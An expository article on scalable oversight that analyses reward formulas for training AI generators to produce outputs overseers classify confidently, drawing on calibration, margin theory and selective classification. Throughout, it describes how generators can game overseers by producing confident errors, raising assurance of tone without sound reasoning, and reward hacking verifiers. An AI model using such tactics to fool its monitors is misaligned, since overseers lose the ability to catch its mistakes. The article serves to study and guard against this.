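# Training AI models to produce outputs that overseers can classify with confidence

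## What does it mean to train for outputs that are easy to classify?

Much of AI supervision is classification, in which a person or another model decides whether a system's answer, program or plan is acceptable. Developers usually train the system to produce better outputs, but they can also train it to produce outputs that are easier to classify. These aims are different, and a training run can advance either one while setting back the other. Work on the second aim belongs to scalable oversight, the study of how to supervise AI systems whose work is too plentiful or too difficult for people to check unaided.

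The model being trained is the *generator*. The person or model that judges its outputs is the *overseer*, which many studies call a classifier, verifier, judge or monitor.

### The generator and its reward

In reinforcement learning, the generator produces an output and receives a number, the *reward*. A training algorithm then adjusts the generator so that outputs with high rewards become more probable. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of a thermostat that receives +1 whenever the room is within two degrees of its target. It starts by switching the heater on and off at random, and over many trials it learns to heat the room when the room is cold, without being given that rule. With a language model, the prompt takes the place of the room temperature, and the whole answer counts as one action, which usually receives one reward. That reward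 may come from an answer key or from the overseer.

Language models start this process already capable, and an unrestrained chase after reward can ruin them. Lambert lists repeated text, sudden switches of language, and mathematical reasoning that is easy to follow and ends in badly wrong answers. Most developers therefore subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. The generator π then maximises

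average reward − β · KL(π ‖ π_start)

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the generator's probabilities have moved from those of the starting model. It is zero when the two are identical, and it grows quickly when the generator favours answers that the starting model would almost never have written. A large β keeps the generator close to home; a small β gives it more freedom to pursue reward.

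### The overseer and four solutions

The overseer gives each output a *score* between 0 and 1, its estimate of the probability that the output is acceptable. A *threshold* turns the score into a verdict. With a threshold of 0.5, the overseer accepts outputs that score above 0.5 and rejects the rest. The overseer's *confidence* is how far the score is from 0.5, in either direction, whether or not the verdict is right.

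*Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, an OpenAI study by Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), includes a school maths problem that illustrates this. Two flatmates want to paint rooms of 600, 300 and 250 square feet. A gallon of paint costs $50 and covers up to 400 square feet, and they split the cost equally. They need three gallons, so each pays $75. Here are four solutions, with scores chosen for illustration.

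| Solution | What it does | Correct? | Score | Confidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Adds the areas, divides by 400, rounds 2.875 up to 3 gallons, answers $75 | Yes | 0.95 | 0.45 | Accept |
| B | Reaches $75 after several tangled, overlapping attempts | Yes | 0.60 | 0.10 | Accept |
| C | Sets out every step neatly, but gets 3.25 from 1,150 ÷ 400, buys 4 gallons, answers $100 | No | 0.90 | 0.40 | Accept |
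| D | Ignores the rooms, halves the price of one gallon, answers $25 | No | 0.05 | 0.45 | Reject |

Solution C is a real example that one of Kirchner and colleagues' models wrote in training, and their verifier scored it highly. That score is a *confident error*, a wrong verdict that the overseer gives with high confidence.

Solution B is correct but hard to judge, while D is wrong and very easy to judge. Correctness depends only on the solution, but ease of classification also depends on the overseer. A patient mathematician, for example, might give B a score of 0.99.

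Training only for correctness can produce many outputs that are hard to classify. When Kirchner and colleagues rewarded a model only for right answers, its solutions grew longer because it solved each question in several ways. Eventually the solutions became largely unintelligible, though they still ended in the right number. Contractors given 45 seconds per solution judged them more slowly and less accurately than solutions the model had written before training.

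Wrong answers can get harder to judge too. In *Justified or Just Convincing?*, Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) asked whether the reasoning that accompanies an answer helps a rater tell if the answer is correct. They divided the cases into four groups, according to whether the answer was right and whether a rater who saw only the answer judged it correctly, and averaged the raters' accuracy over the groups with equal weight. A rater who accepts everything scores 0.5 on this measure, however good the model is. Over its training stages, the open model Tulu3.1-8B gained 0.56 in accuracy on a set of grade-school problems, while the raters' score hardly changed. During the stage that tuned the model towards preferred responses, raters' accuracy fell from 0.717 to 0.602 on wrong answers they had accepted without seeing the reasoning. Across seven models, the most accurate tended to rank among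 the lowest on this measure.

The raters in these comparisons were small language models, whose verdicts agreed only moderately with those of 19 undergraduates on a sample of maths problems. Selection may also explain part of the gap between models, since the mistakes a stronger model still makes tend to be on harder questions. Even so, the results give no evidence that making a model more accurate automatically makes its outputs easier to judge.

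### Why anyone would want this

The plainest reason to train for outputs that are easy to classify is that reviewers have limited time. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that a team of coding agents can double its output of software patches overnight, but its human reviewers can't double the number they review. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) argues that review becomes nominal once the volume of material persistently exceeds what reviewers can handle. Time can be a constraint even when reviewers are able to judge outputs themselves. The essay *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem* describes researchers who can judge a few outputs, but only slowly and at great expense. A generator that produces outputs that are easier to classify makes each of their judgments faster and less expensive.

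Overseers may also be less capable than the models they check. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) starts from the need for less capable systems, including people, to check the work of more capable ones. People already struggle to judge safety-relevant material. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026), the majority answer of three unassisted raters was correct on 62.5% of 3,957 items. If overseers cannot be made much stronger, the other option is to train models to produce outputs that are easier to judge.

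Outputs that are easier to classify also leave fewer cases to escalate to people. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, built an AI fact-checker and ran it on 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models. The fact-checker judged each sentence up to 50 times, and the share of its verdicts that agreed served as its confidence. Its verdict stood where that share exceeded 0.62, and the other 280 sentences went to people. The people were right on 71.3% of these and the fact-checker on 60.5%, so sending them to people raised overall accuracy from 87.7% to 89.3%.

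Under a similar rule, B would go to a person because the overseer gives its own verdict only a 0.60 chance of being right. A, C and D would not go to a person, and the overseer would judge A and D correctly. D is a desirable output even though it is wrong, because the overseer rejects it at once and nobody acts on it.

### The worry

If the reward is just the overseer's confidence, the four solutions earn 0.45, 0.10, 0.40 and 0.45. C, a wrong solution that the overseer accepts, earns four times as much as the correct solution B.

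How much this matters depends on β. Lambert derives the best possible generator under the penalised objective. This generator's probability for each answer is the starting probability multiplied by exp(reward/β), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. For example, a generator might start out writing mostly Bs.

| Solution | Share at the start | After training, β = 1 | After training, β = 0.1 |
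|---|---|---|---|
| A (correct, 0.95) | 20% | 24% | 53% |
| B (correct, 0.60) | 60% | 52% | 5% |
| C (incorrect, 0.90) | 10% | 12% | 16% |
| D (incorrect, 0.05) | 10% | 12% | 26% |

With β at 0.1, the hard cases almost vanish, but the share of correct solutions drops from 80% to 58%, and the share on which the overseer is wrong rises from 10% to 16%. Anyone who tracked only the overseer's confidence or the number of escalations would still call the training a success. The outcome depends on the starting mix. If the generator had started with equal shares of all four, C would have fallen slightly, from 25% to 23%. The outcome also depends on the reward, and one that also counted correctness would treat C quite differently.

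The arithmetic makes the method look better than it is in one respect, because it lets the generator choose only among four fixed solutions. A real generator can find new ones, and if the overseer favours tidy layout, reinforcement learning is likely to find that weakness. Lambert describes the general pattern, *over-optimisation*, in which the reward is a proxy for something that developers cannot measure directly. The reward keeps rising in training, while real quality rises for a while and then falls.

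The KL penalty doesn't fix this either. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls it a "last-resort hedge". The penalty limits how much a flawed reward can change the generator, but it doesn't correct the reward. The paper also notes that some recent large training runs omit the penalty.

### Calibration

Whether an overseer's confidence can be trusted depends on its *calibration*, the agreement between its stated confidence and the share of its verdicts that turn out right. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) gives the example of a model that always states a confidence of 0.7 and is right 70% of the time, which makes it perfectly calibrated. If a calibrated overseer scores 100 solutions at 0.90, about 90 will be correct and about ten will be incorrect.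 A single confident error therefore doesn't show that an overseer is badly calibrated, but too many errors for its stated confidence would.

Overseers whose confidence has been tested are often overconfident. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), a language model compared pairs of answers and estimated the probability that the first was better. Where its estimates averaged 0.88, the first answer won 76% of the time. *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (2026) tested a verifier that estimates whether claims have support. It scored some claims at about 0.05, which amounts to 95% confidence in rejecting them, but 29% of those claims had support.

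An overseer can also be perfectly calibrated and still be unable to tell A from C. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that this happens when the overseer gives every solution the same score, equal to the generator's overall accuracy. Calibration describes a population of outputs, and training the generator changes that population. If the generator finds a new way to get a score of 0.90, it can produce many wrong solutions with that score, even while the overseer's scores for older solutions remain just as well calibrated.

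### Changing the overseer or changing the outputs

An overseer can become more confident and make fewer mistakes for two separate reasons. The first is that the overseer has improved. When Jain and colleagues gave their human raters search results and selected evidence, accuracy over the whole set rose from 89.3% to 91.3% on the same sentences. The second is that the generator has been trained to write differently, which changes what the overseer has to judge. Some methods do both, such as the prover-verifier games of Kirchner and colleagues, which alternate between training the generator and training the overseer.

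In the four-solution example, a better overseer detects that 1,150 ÷ 400 is not 3.25 and lowers C's score to, say, 0.20. A retrained generator rewrites B so that it reads like A, while the overseer stays the same. To tell which has happened, an experimenter has to test the new overseer on old outputs or show the new outputs to an overseer that took no part in the training. The distinction matters because an overseer that has not improved will still score C at 0.90 the next time any model writes it.

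## Which rewards express classifier confidence, and how do they differ?

To train a generator towards outputs that an overseer can classify with confidence, a developer has to express that aim as a number. Four formulas are natural candidates, and they disagree sharply about the paint solutions A to D. Write s for the overseer's score and c for correctness, with c = 1 for a correct output and c = 0 for an incorrect one. The candidates are:

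- the *score* itself, s
- *two-sided confidence*, |2s − 1|
- *signed margin*, (2c − 1)(2s − 1)
- the *gated score*, c · s, which pays the score only when the output is correct

The expression 2s − 1 rescales the score to run from −1 (certain rejection) through 0 (undecided) to +1 (certain acceptance). Two-sided confidence is the absolute value of this expression, which is twice the confidence defined earlier. Signed margin multiplies the expression by +1 for correct outputs and −1 for incorrect ones, so it is positive whenever the verdict is right.

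| Reward | A (correct, 0.95) | B (correct, 0.60) | C (incorrect, 0.90) | D (incorrect, 0.05) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| Two-sided confidence | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Signed margin | 0.90 | 0.20 | −0.80 | 0.90 |
| Gated score | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0 | 0 |

### What each formula pays for

The score rewards acceptance, so D gets almost nothing even though any overseer can dismiss it at a glance. Many verifiers output only yes or no, which makes the reward 1 for acceptance and 0 for rejection, so A, B and C all get 1. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning with verifier rewards, calls an accepted but incorrect response a "hack". A hack gets the same reward as a correct response, but the generator can still learn to produce one more often than the other.

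Two-sided confidence does pay for ease of classification, and it needs no answer key. Its weakness, as before, is that it pays well for C. A close relative is negative entropy. The entropy of a score, in bits, is

H(s) = −s log₂ s − (1 − s) log₂(1 − s)

which equals 1 at s = 0.5 and falls to 0 as the overseer becomes certain. A reward of 1 − H(s) gives A and D 0.71, C 0.53 and B 0.03, the same order as before. The difference is in the incentives along the way. Raising a score from 0.60 to 0.70 adds 0.20 to two-sided confidence but only 0.09 to the entropy reward, while raising it from 0.85 to 0.95 adds 0.20 and 0.32. Entropy therefore puts most of the pressure on outputs that the overseer already finds easy, which is an odd way to spend training if the aim is to clear up doubtful cases.

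Signed margin is the only one of the four that punishes C. To compute it, someone has to know which outputs are correct. It also gives A and D the same reward, and gives the wrong answer D more than the correct answer B. A generator could earn close to the maximum by making a blatant mistake on every question. So signed margin cannot stand alone, and a developer would add it to a reward for correctness:

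reward = c + λ · (2c − 1)(2s − 1)

If the weight λ is below one half, every correct output earns more than every incorrect one. This is because a correct output earns at least 1 − λ, even if the overseer rejects it with certainty, and an incorrect output earns at most λ. With λ = 0.4, the solutions earn 1.36 (A), 1.08 (B), −0.32 (C) and 0.36 (D). Most people would want this order, with both correct solutions above the incorrect ones and the obviously incorrect solution (D) above the deceptive one (C).

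The gated score also ranks A first and B second, but it gives both C and D zero, so it doesn't reward the generator for making its mistakes visible. This hardly matters if the model is almost never wrong, but if it fails on a fifth of its questions, the difference between C and D determines whether anyone notices those failures.

The developer consults an overseer even when an answer key exists, because the key covers only the training problems. The developer hopes that habits learned on them, such as laying out each step, will carry over to problems where the overseer has only the model's output to judge from. Kirchner and colleagues trained on school maths problems with known answers for this reason, and tried variants of the score, the signed margin and the gated score.

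### What each formula does to the generator

Lambert's formula for the best generator under a KL penalty turns these rewards into predicted mixtures. Start again with 20% A, 60% B, 10% C and 10% D, and set β to 0.2. (For two-sided confidence, this gives the same mixture as β = 0.1 did before.)

| Reward | A | B | C | D | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20% | 60% | 10% | 10% | 80% |
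| Score | 52% | 27% | 20% | <1% | 79% |
| Two-sided confidence | 53% | 5% | 16% | 26% | 58% |
| Signed margin | 63% | 6% | <1% | 31% | 69% |
| Gated score | 65% | 34% | <1% | <1% | 99% |
| Correctness + 0.4 × signed margin | 57% | 42% | <1% | <1% | >99% |

Rewarding the score barely changes accuracy but doubles the share of confident errors. Rewarding the signed margin nearly eliminates those errors but lowers accuracy by 11 points, because D displaces B.

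*Threshold-Guided Optimization for Visual Generative Models* (Bai, Lei and colleagues, 2026) shows that an output becomes more common only if its reward exceeds β · log Z, where Z is the average of exp(reward/β) over the starting model's outputs. When the reward is the score, this threshold is 0.76 in this example. C exceeds it with 0.90, but B, though correct, falls short with 0.60. Because Z is an average over all outputs, a few with very high scores can raise the threshold for the rest.

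Nobody can compute Z for a real generator, since it runs over every possible output. Bai and colleagues, who train image and video generators, replace the bar with a threshold τ, usually the median score. Training raises the probability of images that score above τ and lowers it for images that score below τ. Each image has weight 1 + 5·|s − τ|, so training pushes harder when confidence is higher. Under this scheme D would become rarer, whereas a two-sided reward makes it more common.

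The scheme does nothing to stop C. The median of the four illustrative scores is 0.75, so training would push C up and B down equally strongly. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that noise and bias in the scores can pass into the labels. Their method received higher average ratings from five automated image scorers than rival methods did in nearly every comparison, but such ratings can't reveal images that the scorers confidently misjudge.

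### Margins in classical machine learning

The signed margin is much older than language models. It comes from research on training classifiers, where the examples are fixed and the classifier changes. That research gives good reasons to want large margins and shows when those reasons apply.

Cortes and Vapnik developed the support vector machine in *Support-Vector Networks* (1995). In its simplest form, it separates two classes with a flat boundary. It computes f(x) = w·x + b, where x lists an example's features, w holds a weight for each feature and b is a constant. It accepts the example if f(x) is positive. If y is the true label, +1 or −1, the margin is y·f(x), which is positive when the classification is correct. Many boundaries may separate the same training examples, and the machine picks the one with the widest gap on either side. Only the examples at the edge of the gap, called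 *support vectors*, determine where the boundary lies.

Real data often can't be separated without mistakes. The usual remedy, the soft margin, appears in Larsen and Schalburg (2025), in *Tight Generalization Bounds for Large-Margin Halfspaces*, as a problem equivalent to minimising

‖w‖² + λ · Σ max(0, 1 − y·f(x))

where λ is again a weight that the developer chooses. The term inside the sum is the *hinge loss*. An example with a margin of 2 costs nothing, one with a margin of 0.3 costs 0.7, and one with a margin of −2 costs 3. A correct verdict by a narrow margin still carries a cost, but once the margin reaches 1 there is nothing more to gain. The rewards in the previous tables have no such cap. A developer could add one, so that a generator gains nothing by pushing a score from 0.95 to 0.99.

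The term ‖w‖², the squared length of the weight vector, prevents the classifier from increasing its margins just by scaling up its weights. Multiplying every weight and the constant b by ten makes every value of f ten times larger without changing any classification, so a margin is informative only if the scale of f is fixed.

*Boosting the Margin* (Schapire, Freund and colleagues, 1998) links wider margins to fewer errors on new examples. It describes a classifier that recognises letters by weighted vote, with one voter added per round. After five rounds the classifier made no mistakes on its training examples, yet its error on new examples kept falling, from 8.4% at round 5 to 3.1% at round 1,000. For a vote between two labels, the margin is the weight behind the correct label minus the weight behind the wrong one. (If 95% of the weight accepts a correct solution, the margin is 0.90, the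 same as A's signed margin.) The smallest margins on the training examples grew after round 5, when about 7.7% of the examples had margins below 0.5. By round 100, none did.

They then proved a bound on the error. Larsen and Schalburg (2025), in *Tight Margin-Based Generalization Bounds for Voting Classifiers over Finite Hypothesis Sets*, restate it in a cleaner form. With probability at least 1 − δ,

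error on new examples ≤ (share of training examples with margin ≤ θ) + k · √( ln n · ln|H| / (θ²n) + ln(e/δ)/n )

Here n is the number of training examples, |H| is the number of simple classifiers available as voters, k is a constant, and θ is any margin between 0 and 1. A larger θ shrinks the square root but adds more examples to the first term. If nearly all the margins are large, both terms can be small. The main term depends on θ and n through θ²n, so doubling the margin helps about as much as quadrupling the number of examples.

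The proof uses the fact that when most examples have large margins, small changes to the voting weights rarely flip a verdict. A much simpler vote, chosen from a limited list, would therefore give nearly the same verdicts, and simple rules that fit many examples seldom do so by luck. Bartlett (1996), in *For valid generalization, the size of the weights is more important*, had reached a related result for neural networks. The error is at most the share of training examples that the network fails to classify as "distinctly correct", plus a term that depends on the size of the weights and does not have to grow with the number of weights.

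Schapire and colleagues called their bounds too loose to give numerical predictions, but the dependence on the margin is real. Larsen and Schalburg tightened the bound until it matched a known lower bound up to constant factors, for nearly all training set sizes.

Training a generator on an overseer's confidence doesn't meet two conditions of these theorems. First, the true labels of the training examples must be known, because the margins are signed. Second, new examples must be drawn independently from the same fixed distribution as the training examples, but training the generator changes the distribution in response to the overseer's scores.

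### Confidence without labels

There is a classical precedent for using confidence without labels. Grandvalet and Bengio (2004), in *Semi-supervised Learning by Entropy Minimization*, trained classifiers on a few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones by maximising

log-likelihood of the known labels − λ · entropy of the verdicts on unlabelled examples

The entropy term moves the classifier's decision boundary away from regions where examples are dense, because a boundary there would leave the classifier uncertain about many of them. If the classes form separate clusters, the boundary ends up in the gap between them.

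The method was tested on artificial data with two overlapping clusters in 50 dimensions, in 75 combinations of overlap and sample size. Its average error was 14.1%, compared with 14.9% for a similar classifier that ignored the unlabelled examples and 10.4% for one trained with all the labels. Most of the benefit came when the classes overlapped little. In another test, the true boundary ran through the middle of each cluster, so the gap between clusters did not separate the classes. The method did about as well as training on the labelled data alone, because choosing λ by performance on held-out labelled examples gave a value close to zero.

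So labels are still essential for anchoring the boundary and revealing when confidence is misleading. Grandvalet and Bengio also had to keep the classifier smooth, because one that changes abruptly between neighbouring examples can be certain about all of them without finding any real gap. In their method, training doesn't change the unlabelled examples. CatGAN, an image generator, later used the same entropy as a reward for the generator, and some recent methods reward a language model for being certain of its own answers. In both cases, the examples can change to suit the classifier.

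### Moving the examples instead of the boundary

A linear overseer with two features shows what goes wrong. Let a measure the soundness of an answer's reasoning and b the assurance of its tone, and let the overseer compute

f = 2a + b − 1

and accept the answer if f is positive. Suppose this overseer learned from sound, assured answers (a = 1, b = 1) and unsound, hesitant ones (a = 0, b = 0). The sound answers get f = 2 and the unsound ones f = −1. All the verdicts are right, every margin is at least 1, and the hinge loss is zero. By every classical test this is an excellent classifier.

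If a stays at 0 and b rises from 0 to 3, with the overseer unchanged, the score f rises from −1 to +2. The reasoning is as bad as before, but the answer now gets the same f as the sound, assured answers in the training data, and twice the f of a sound answer in a plain tone (a = 1, b = 0). Its margin falls from +1 to −2, and its hinge loss rises from 0 to 3.

If f stands in for 2s − 1, the score reward rises along the whole path, signed margin falls along the whole path, and the gated score stays at zero. Two-sided confidence, |f|, drops from 1 to 0 as b rises to 1, then climbs to 2. A generator that increases two-sided confidence in small steps would therefore strengthen the overseer's existing leaning, making an unsound answer less assured if the overseer leans towards rejecting it and more assured if the overseer leans towards accepting it.

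Whether a generator adds tone or soundness depends on how much effort each takes. *Strategic classification*, the study of classifiers whose subjects adapt to them, formalizes this choice. According to *PAC Learning with Improvements* (2025), early work in the field assumed that people facing rejection alter their features without really improving, and later work allowed for real improvement. *On classification of strategic agents who can both game and improve* (2022) shows that if someone facing a linear classifier gains by changing, they will change the feature with the most weight per unit of effort. Suppose a unit of soundness takes 4 units of effort and a unit of tone takes 1. Soundness then yields 2/4 = 0.5 points of f per unit of effort and tone yields 1, so the generator adds tone. If a unit of soundness took less than 2 units of effort, the same overseer would elicit better reasoning.

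The 2022 paper proves that if the classifier that correctly separates qualified from unqualified candidates also makes real improvement their best strategy, no other classifier does better. Every candidate who has the means to become qualified does so and is classified correctly. Whether pressure from an overseer is corrupting therefore depends on whether doing better work is the easiest way to raise the score. A developer can influence that by lowering the weight the overseer gives to tone.

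Another response is to move the threshold in advance. *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* (2026) calculates how far a subject can shift its score by multiplying the gain from acceptance by the highest ratio of a feature's weight to the effort of changing it by one unit. If acceptance is worth 3 units of effort and the ratio is 1, as it is here, the shift is 3 × 1 = 3. If the threshold rises from 0 to 3, the verdicts are right again, because the unsound answer can reach only f = 2 while the plain, sound answer can reach 4. But sound answers now have to adopt the assured tone too, and the developer has to know how far the generator can shift its score. Nobody has a reliable figure for that for a language model in training.

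The margin needs a new definition when examples respond to the classifier. *Generalized Strategic Classification and the Case of Aligned Incentives* (2022) argues that maximising the ordinary margin loses its guarantees in this setting, and proposes a hinge loss with a reference point that shifts to allow for the response. The 2026 paper similarly counts errors on the examples after they have moved, using the labels they then have. The equivalent for a trained generator is to measure the overseer's errors on its new outputs, after finding out which of them are correct.

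### What a true margin is worth

Large margins are still desirable, because an overseer's score can shift when a reviewer is tired or an instruction is reworded. Suppose the score is normally distributed across readings, with a standard deviation of 0.1. The correct solution B, with an average score of 0.60, then falls below the threshold in about 16% of readings. If the generator learns to lay out the same reasoning clearly and the average rises to 0.80, that happens in only about one in 740 readings, even though the overseer is no more capable than before.

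Schapire and colleagues note that small changes are unlikely to flip a verdict with a large margin of either sign, so wrong verdicts can be as stable as right ones. Under a rule like Jain and colleagues', which sends a case to a person only when repeated verdicts disagree, a few checks would probably be enough to escalate an incorrect solution that averages 0.60, because the overseer would reject it in 16% of readings. The overseer would reject C, which averages 0.90, only about once in 30,000 readings, so the rule would almost never send it to a person.

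## When does a more confident overseer make fewer mistakes?

An overseer that can pass difficult cases to a person will make fewer mistakes than one that has to decide every case, provided that its wrong verdicts tend to be its less confident ones. *Selective classification*, the study of this arrangement, gives conditions under which higher confidence means fewer errors. Most of these conditions assume that the outputs do not change in response to the overseer.

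### Chow's rule

Let w = max(s, 1 − s), the overseer's own estimate of the probability that its verdict is right. (This equals one half plus half of the two-sided confidence |2s − 1|.) Suppose a wrong verdict has a loss of 1 and an escalation has a loss of d. Deciding has an average loss of 1 − w, so the overseer should escalate whenever 1 − w is greater than d. This is Chow's rule, named after C. K. Chow, whose *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) worked out its consequences. *Probability of Error, Equivocation, and the Chernoff Bound* (Hellman and Raviv, 1970) states that the overseer should escalate if w is below a threshold t, which here equals 1 − d. If d is 0.1, t is 0.9. Of the four paint solutions, the overseer would then escalate only B, although C lies exactly on the threshold.

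Chow also showed that the error rate can be calculated from the escalation rates alone. Each output that the overseer decides adds 1 − w to the expected number of errors, so 100 outputs at w = 0.95 and 50 at w = 0.90 should contain ten errors in total. The calculation requires no labels, which is useful when labels are scarce. But if a generator moves its outputs from w = 0.60 to w = 0.95, the calculated error rate falls even if the real one does not.

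The rule is optimal only if the scores are true probabilities. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* (2000) shows that when the scores contain errors, a separate threshold for each class works better. For example, an overseer that is overconfident only when it accepts could require a score of 0.93 to accept and 0.90 to reject. It would then escalate C and still decide A and D.

### Coverage and selective risk

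Let g(x) be 1 if the overseer decides output x and 0 if it escalates it, and let ℓ(x) be 1 if its verdict on x is wrong and 0 if it is right. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, define

coverage = E[g(x)]

selective risk = E[ℓ(x) · g(x)] / E[g(x)]

Coverage is the share of outputs that the overseer decides, and selective risk is its error rate on those. Each confidence threshold gives one pair of values, and the *risk-coverage curve* plots all the pairs. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, drew such curves for a classifier of ImageNet photographs. When they ranked the photographs by the classifier's highest output probability, its error rate was 10% at 60% coverage. When they ranked them by how much its output varied as parts of the network were randomly switched off, the same classifier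 had an error rate above 20% at the same coverage, so the difference came entirely from the confidence signal.

The curve depends only on how the overseer ranks its verdicts. If the overseer is right on 80% of outputs and ranks all its errors last, selective risk is zero up to 80% coverage and 11% at 90% coverage. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, point out that recalibration does not change the curve if it preserves the order of the scores. They tried temperature scaling, a common recalibration method, on three image classifiers. Calibration improved, but the gap to a perfect ranking barely changed. Averaging five separately trained networks narrowed the gap most, because it changed the order. So a generator that raises w equally on every output, for instance by always sounding more assured, increases coverage at a fixed threshold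 without making the overseer better at separating right verdicts from wrong ones.

Pushing scores to the extremes can make the ranking worse. Rodriguez and Rohrbach (2026), in *Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning*, trained language models to state their confidence in their own answers. The usual reward pulls stated confidence towards 1 for right answers and 0 for wrong ones, so the values bunch together and can't distinguish a fairly safe answer from a very safe one. Their alternative computes a threshold from a whole batch of answers, rewards each answer for being on the correct side of it, and adds a bonus for varied values. On maths problems, both rewards produced models with 73.1% accuracy, but a user keeping errors to 5% could accept 0.8% of answers under the usual reward and 42.4% under the new one. These models were rating themselves, which is a different task from judging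 another model's outputs. Still, a generator rewarded for two-sided confidence also gains by moving every score as far from one half as it can.

### One thousand outputs

Suppose an overseer receives 1,000 outputs, classifies 600, getting 30 wrong, and escalates the other 400. The developer then trains the generator to make the overseer more confident, and the overseer classifies 900 of the next 1,000. It would make 45 errors if its error rate stayed at 5%, but the 300 extra outputs are of a kind it used to be unsure about. If it gets a fifth of those wrong, it makes 60 errors on them and 90 in total.

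| | Before training | After, error rate holds | After, a fifth of the new cases wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decided by the overseer | 600 | 900 | 900 |
| Escalated | 400 | 100 | 100 |
| Errors among decided cases | 30 | 45 | 90 |
| Selective risk | 5% | 5% | 10% |
| All errors, if reviewers get 5% wrong | 50 | 50 | 95 |
| All errors, if reviewers get 29% wrong | 146 | 74 | 119 |

In the last column, undetected errors have tripled while escalations have fallen by three quarters. The overseer's scores could be the same in the last two columns.

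Deciding a case instead of escalating it reduces errors only if the overseer gets such cases wrong less often than a reviewer would. In Jain and colleagues' fact-checking study, people got 29% of the escalated sentences wrong. With reviewers like that, total errors fall even in the pessimistic column, but if reviewers get only 5% wrong, the total almost doubles.

A developer can find out which column applies by checking a sample of the 300 newly decided cases. Fifty of these would contain 2.5 errors on average in one scenario and 10 in the other. Fifty outputs drawn from all 900 decided cases would contain 2.5 or 5, which is too close to tell apart reliably. To find the newly decided cases, the developer can run the old generator on the same prompts and note which of its outputs the overseer would have escalated.

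### Guarantees for outputs that stay the same

El-Yaniv and Wiener asked when an overseer can avoid errors altogether. Their strategy takes a list of possible classification rules and keeps every rule that fits all the labelled examples. The overseer decides a case only if all the remaining rules agree, and otherwise escalates it. If the true rule is on the list and the labels contain no mistakes, the true rule always remains, so a unanimous verdict cannot be wrong. For a finite list, the guaranteed limit on the share of cases escalated shrinks in proportion to 1/m, where m is the number of labelled examples. For infinite lists there is no such guarantee in general. Even with linear classifiers, under some distributions any error-free strategy must escalate every case.

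The linear overseer from the last section, f = 2a + b − 1, which combines soundness (a) with assurance of tone (b), shows how the unanimous strategy differs from a threshold on confidence. Two other rules, a − 0.5 and b − 0.5, fit its training examples equally well. An unsound answer in a very assured tone (a = 0, b = 3) gets a high score from f, but a − 0.5 rejects it, so the unanimous strategy sends it to a person. The strategy is right on every output it decides, so a generator that changes what it writes can reduce the strategy's coverage but can't cause it to make mistakes. Coverage is already poor here, since the strategy also escalates a sound answer in a plain tone, which b − 0.5 rejects. Real overseers are far from meeting these assumptions. Their labels contain mistakes, and so many rules would fit a language model's training examples that at least one would probably disagree with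 the others on almost every output.

Geifman and El-Yaniv tolerate some errors and need much weaker assumptions. Their method takes a fixed classifier, a confidence ranking and m fresh labelled examples. For each threshold it tries, it counts the k errors among the n examples decided, and finds an upper limit b for the true error rate by solving

Σ (from j = 0 to k) C(n, j) · bʲ · (1 − b)ⁿ⁻ʲ = δ / log₂ m

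The left side is the probability of seeing k errors or fewer if the true rate were b. The right side is δ, the acceptable chance that the guarantee fails, divided by the number of thresholds tried (log₂ m, rounded up). If b is below the target, the method tries a lower threshold, which lets the overseer decide more cases; otherwise it tries a higher one. With 30 errors in 600 and a right side of 0.05, b is about 6.7%, so the overseer in the example could not yet guarantee a selective risk of 5%. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, a 1% target gave 78.6% coverage and an actual error rate of 0.92%.

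Language-model judges can use the same approach. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) describes a judge that searches the web when its confidence is low and abstains if its confidence stays low, with a bound on the error rate of the verdicts it does give. In *JEV-as-a-Judge*, Li, Miao and colleagues (2026) studied JEV, a commercial judge that returns a verdict with probabilities but no explanation and is 277 times cheaper than OpenAI's GPT-6. They fixed a confidence threshold in advance, accepted JEV's verdict when its confidence met the threshold, and sent the other 31% of 1,610 pairs of answers to GPT-6. The combination was 0.9 points more accurate than GPT-6 alone, at 41% of its cost. On two new sets of tasks where JEV was much weaker, they used 100 labels per set to choose thresholds, which sent 74% of pairs to GPT-6, and the combination was exactly as accurate as GPT-6 alone.

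So confidence can be a good guide to where an overseer needs help. But none of the answers in Li and colleagues' tests came from a generator trained against JEV, and Geifman and El-Yaniv's guarantee holds only if new cases come from the same distribution as the labelled ones.

### The Bayesian case for rewarding confidence

The best theoretical argument for rewarding confidence does without labels. Suppose that the overseer knows how often the generator writes each kind of solution when it is right and when it is wrong. It can then use Bayes' rule to work out p, the probability that a given solution is correct. A verdict based on p is right with probability max(p, 1 − p), which, as Tamuz (2026), in *The Value and Cost of Information*, explains, is the value of the belief p to someone whose only aim is to be right. Averaged over all outputs,

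accuracy of verdicts = E[max(p, 1 − p)] = ½ + ½ · (average two-sided confidence)

Paying the generator for two-sided confidence therefore gives it the same incentive as paying it for the accuracy of the overseer's verdicts.

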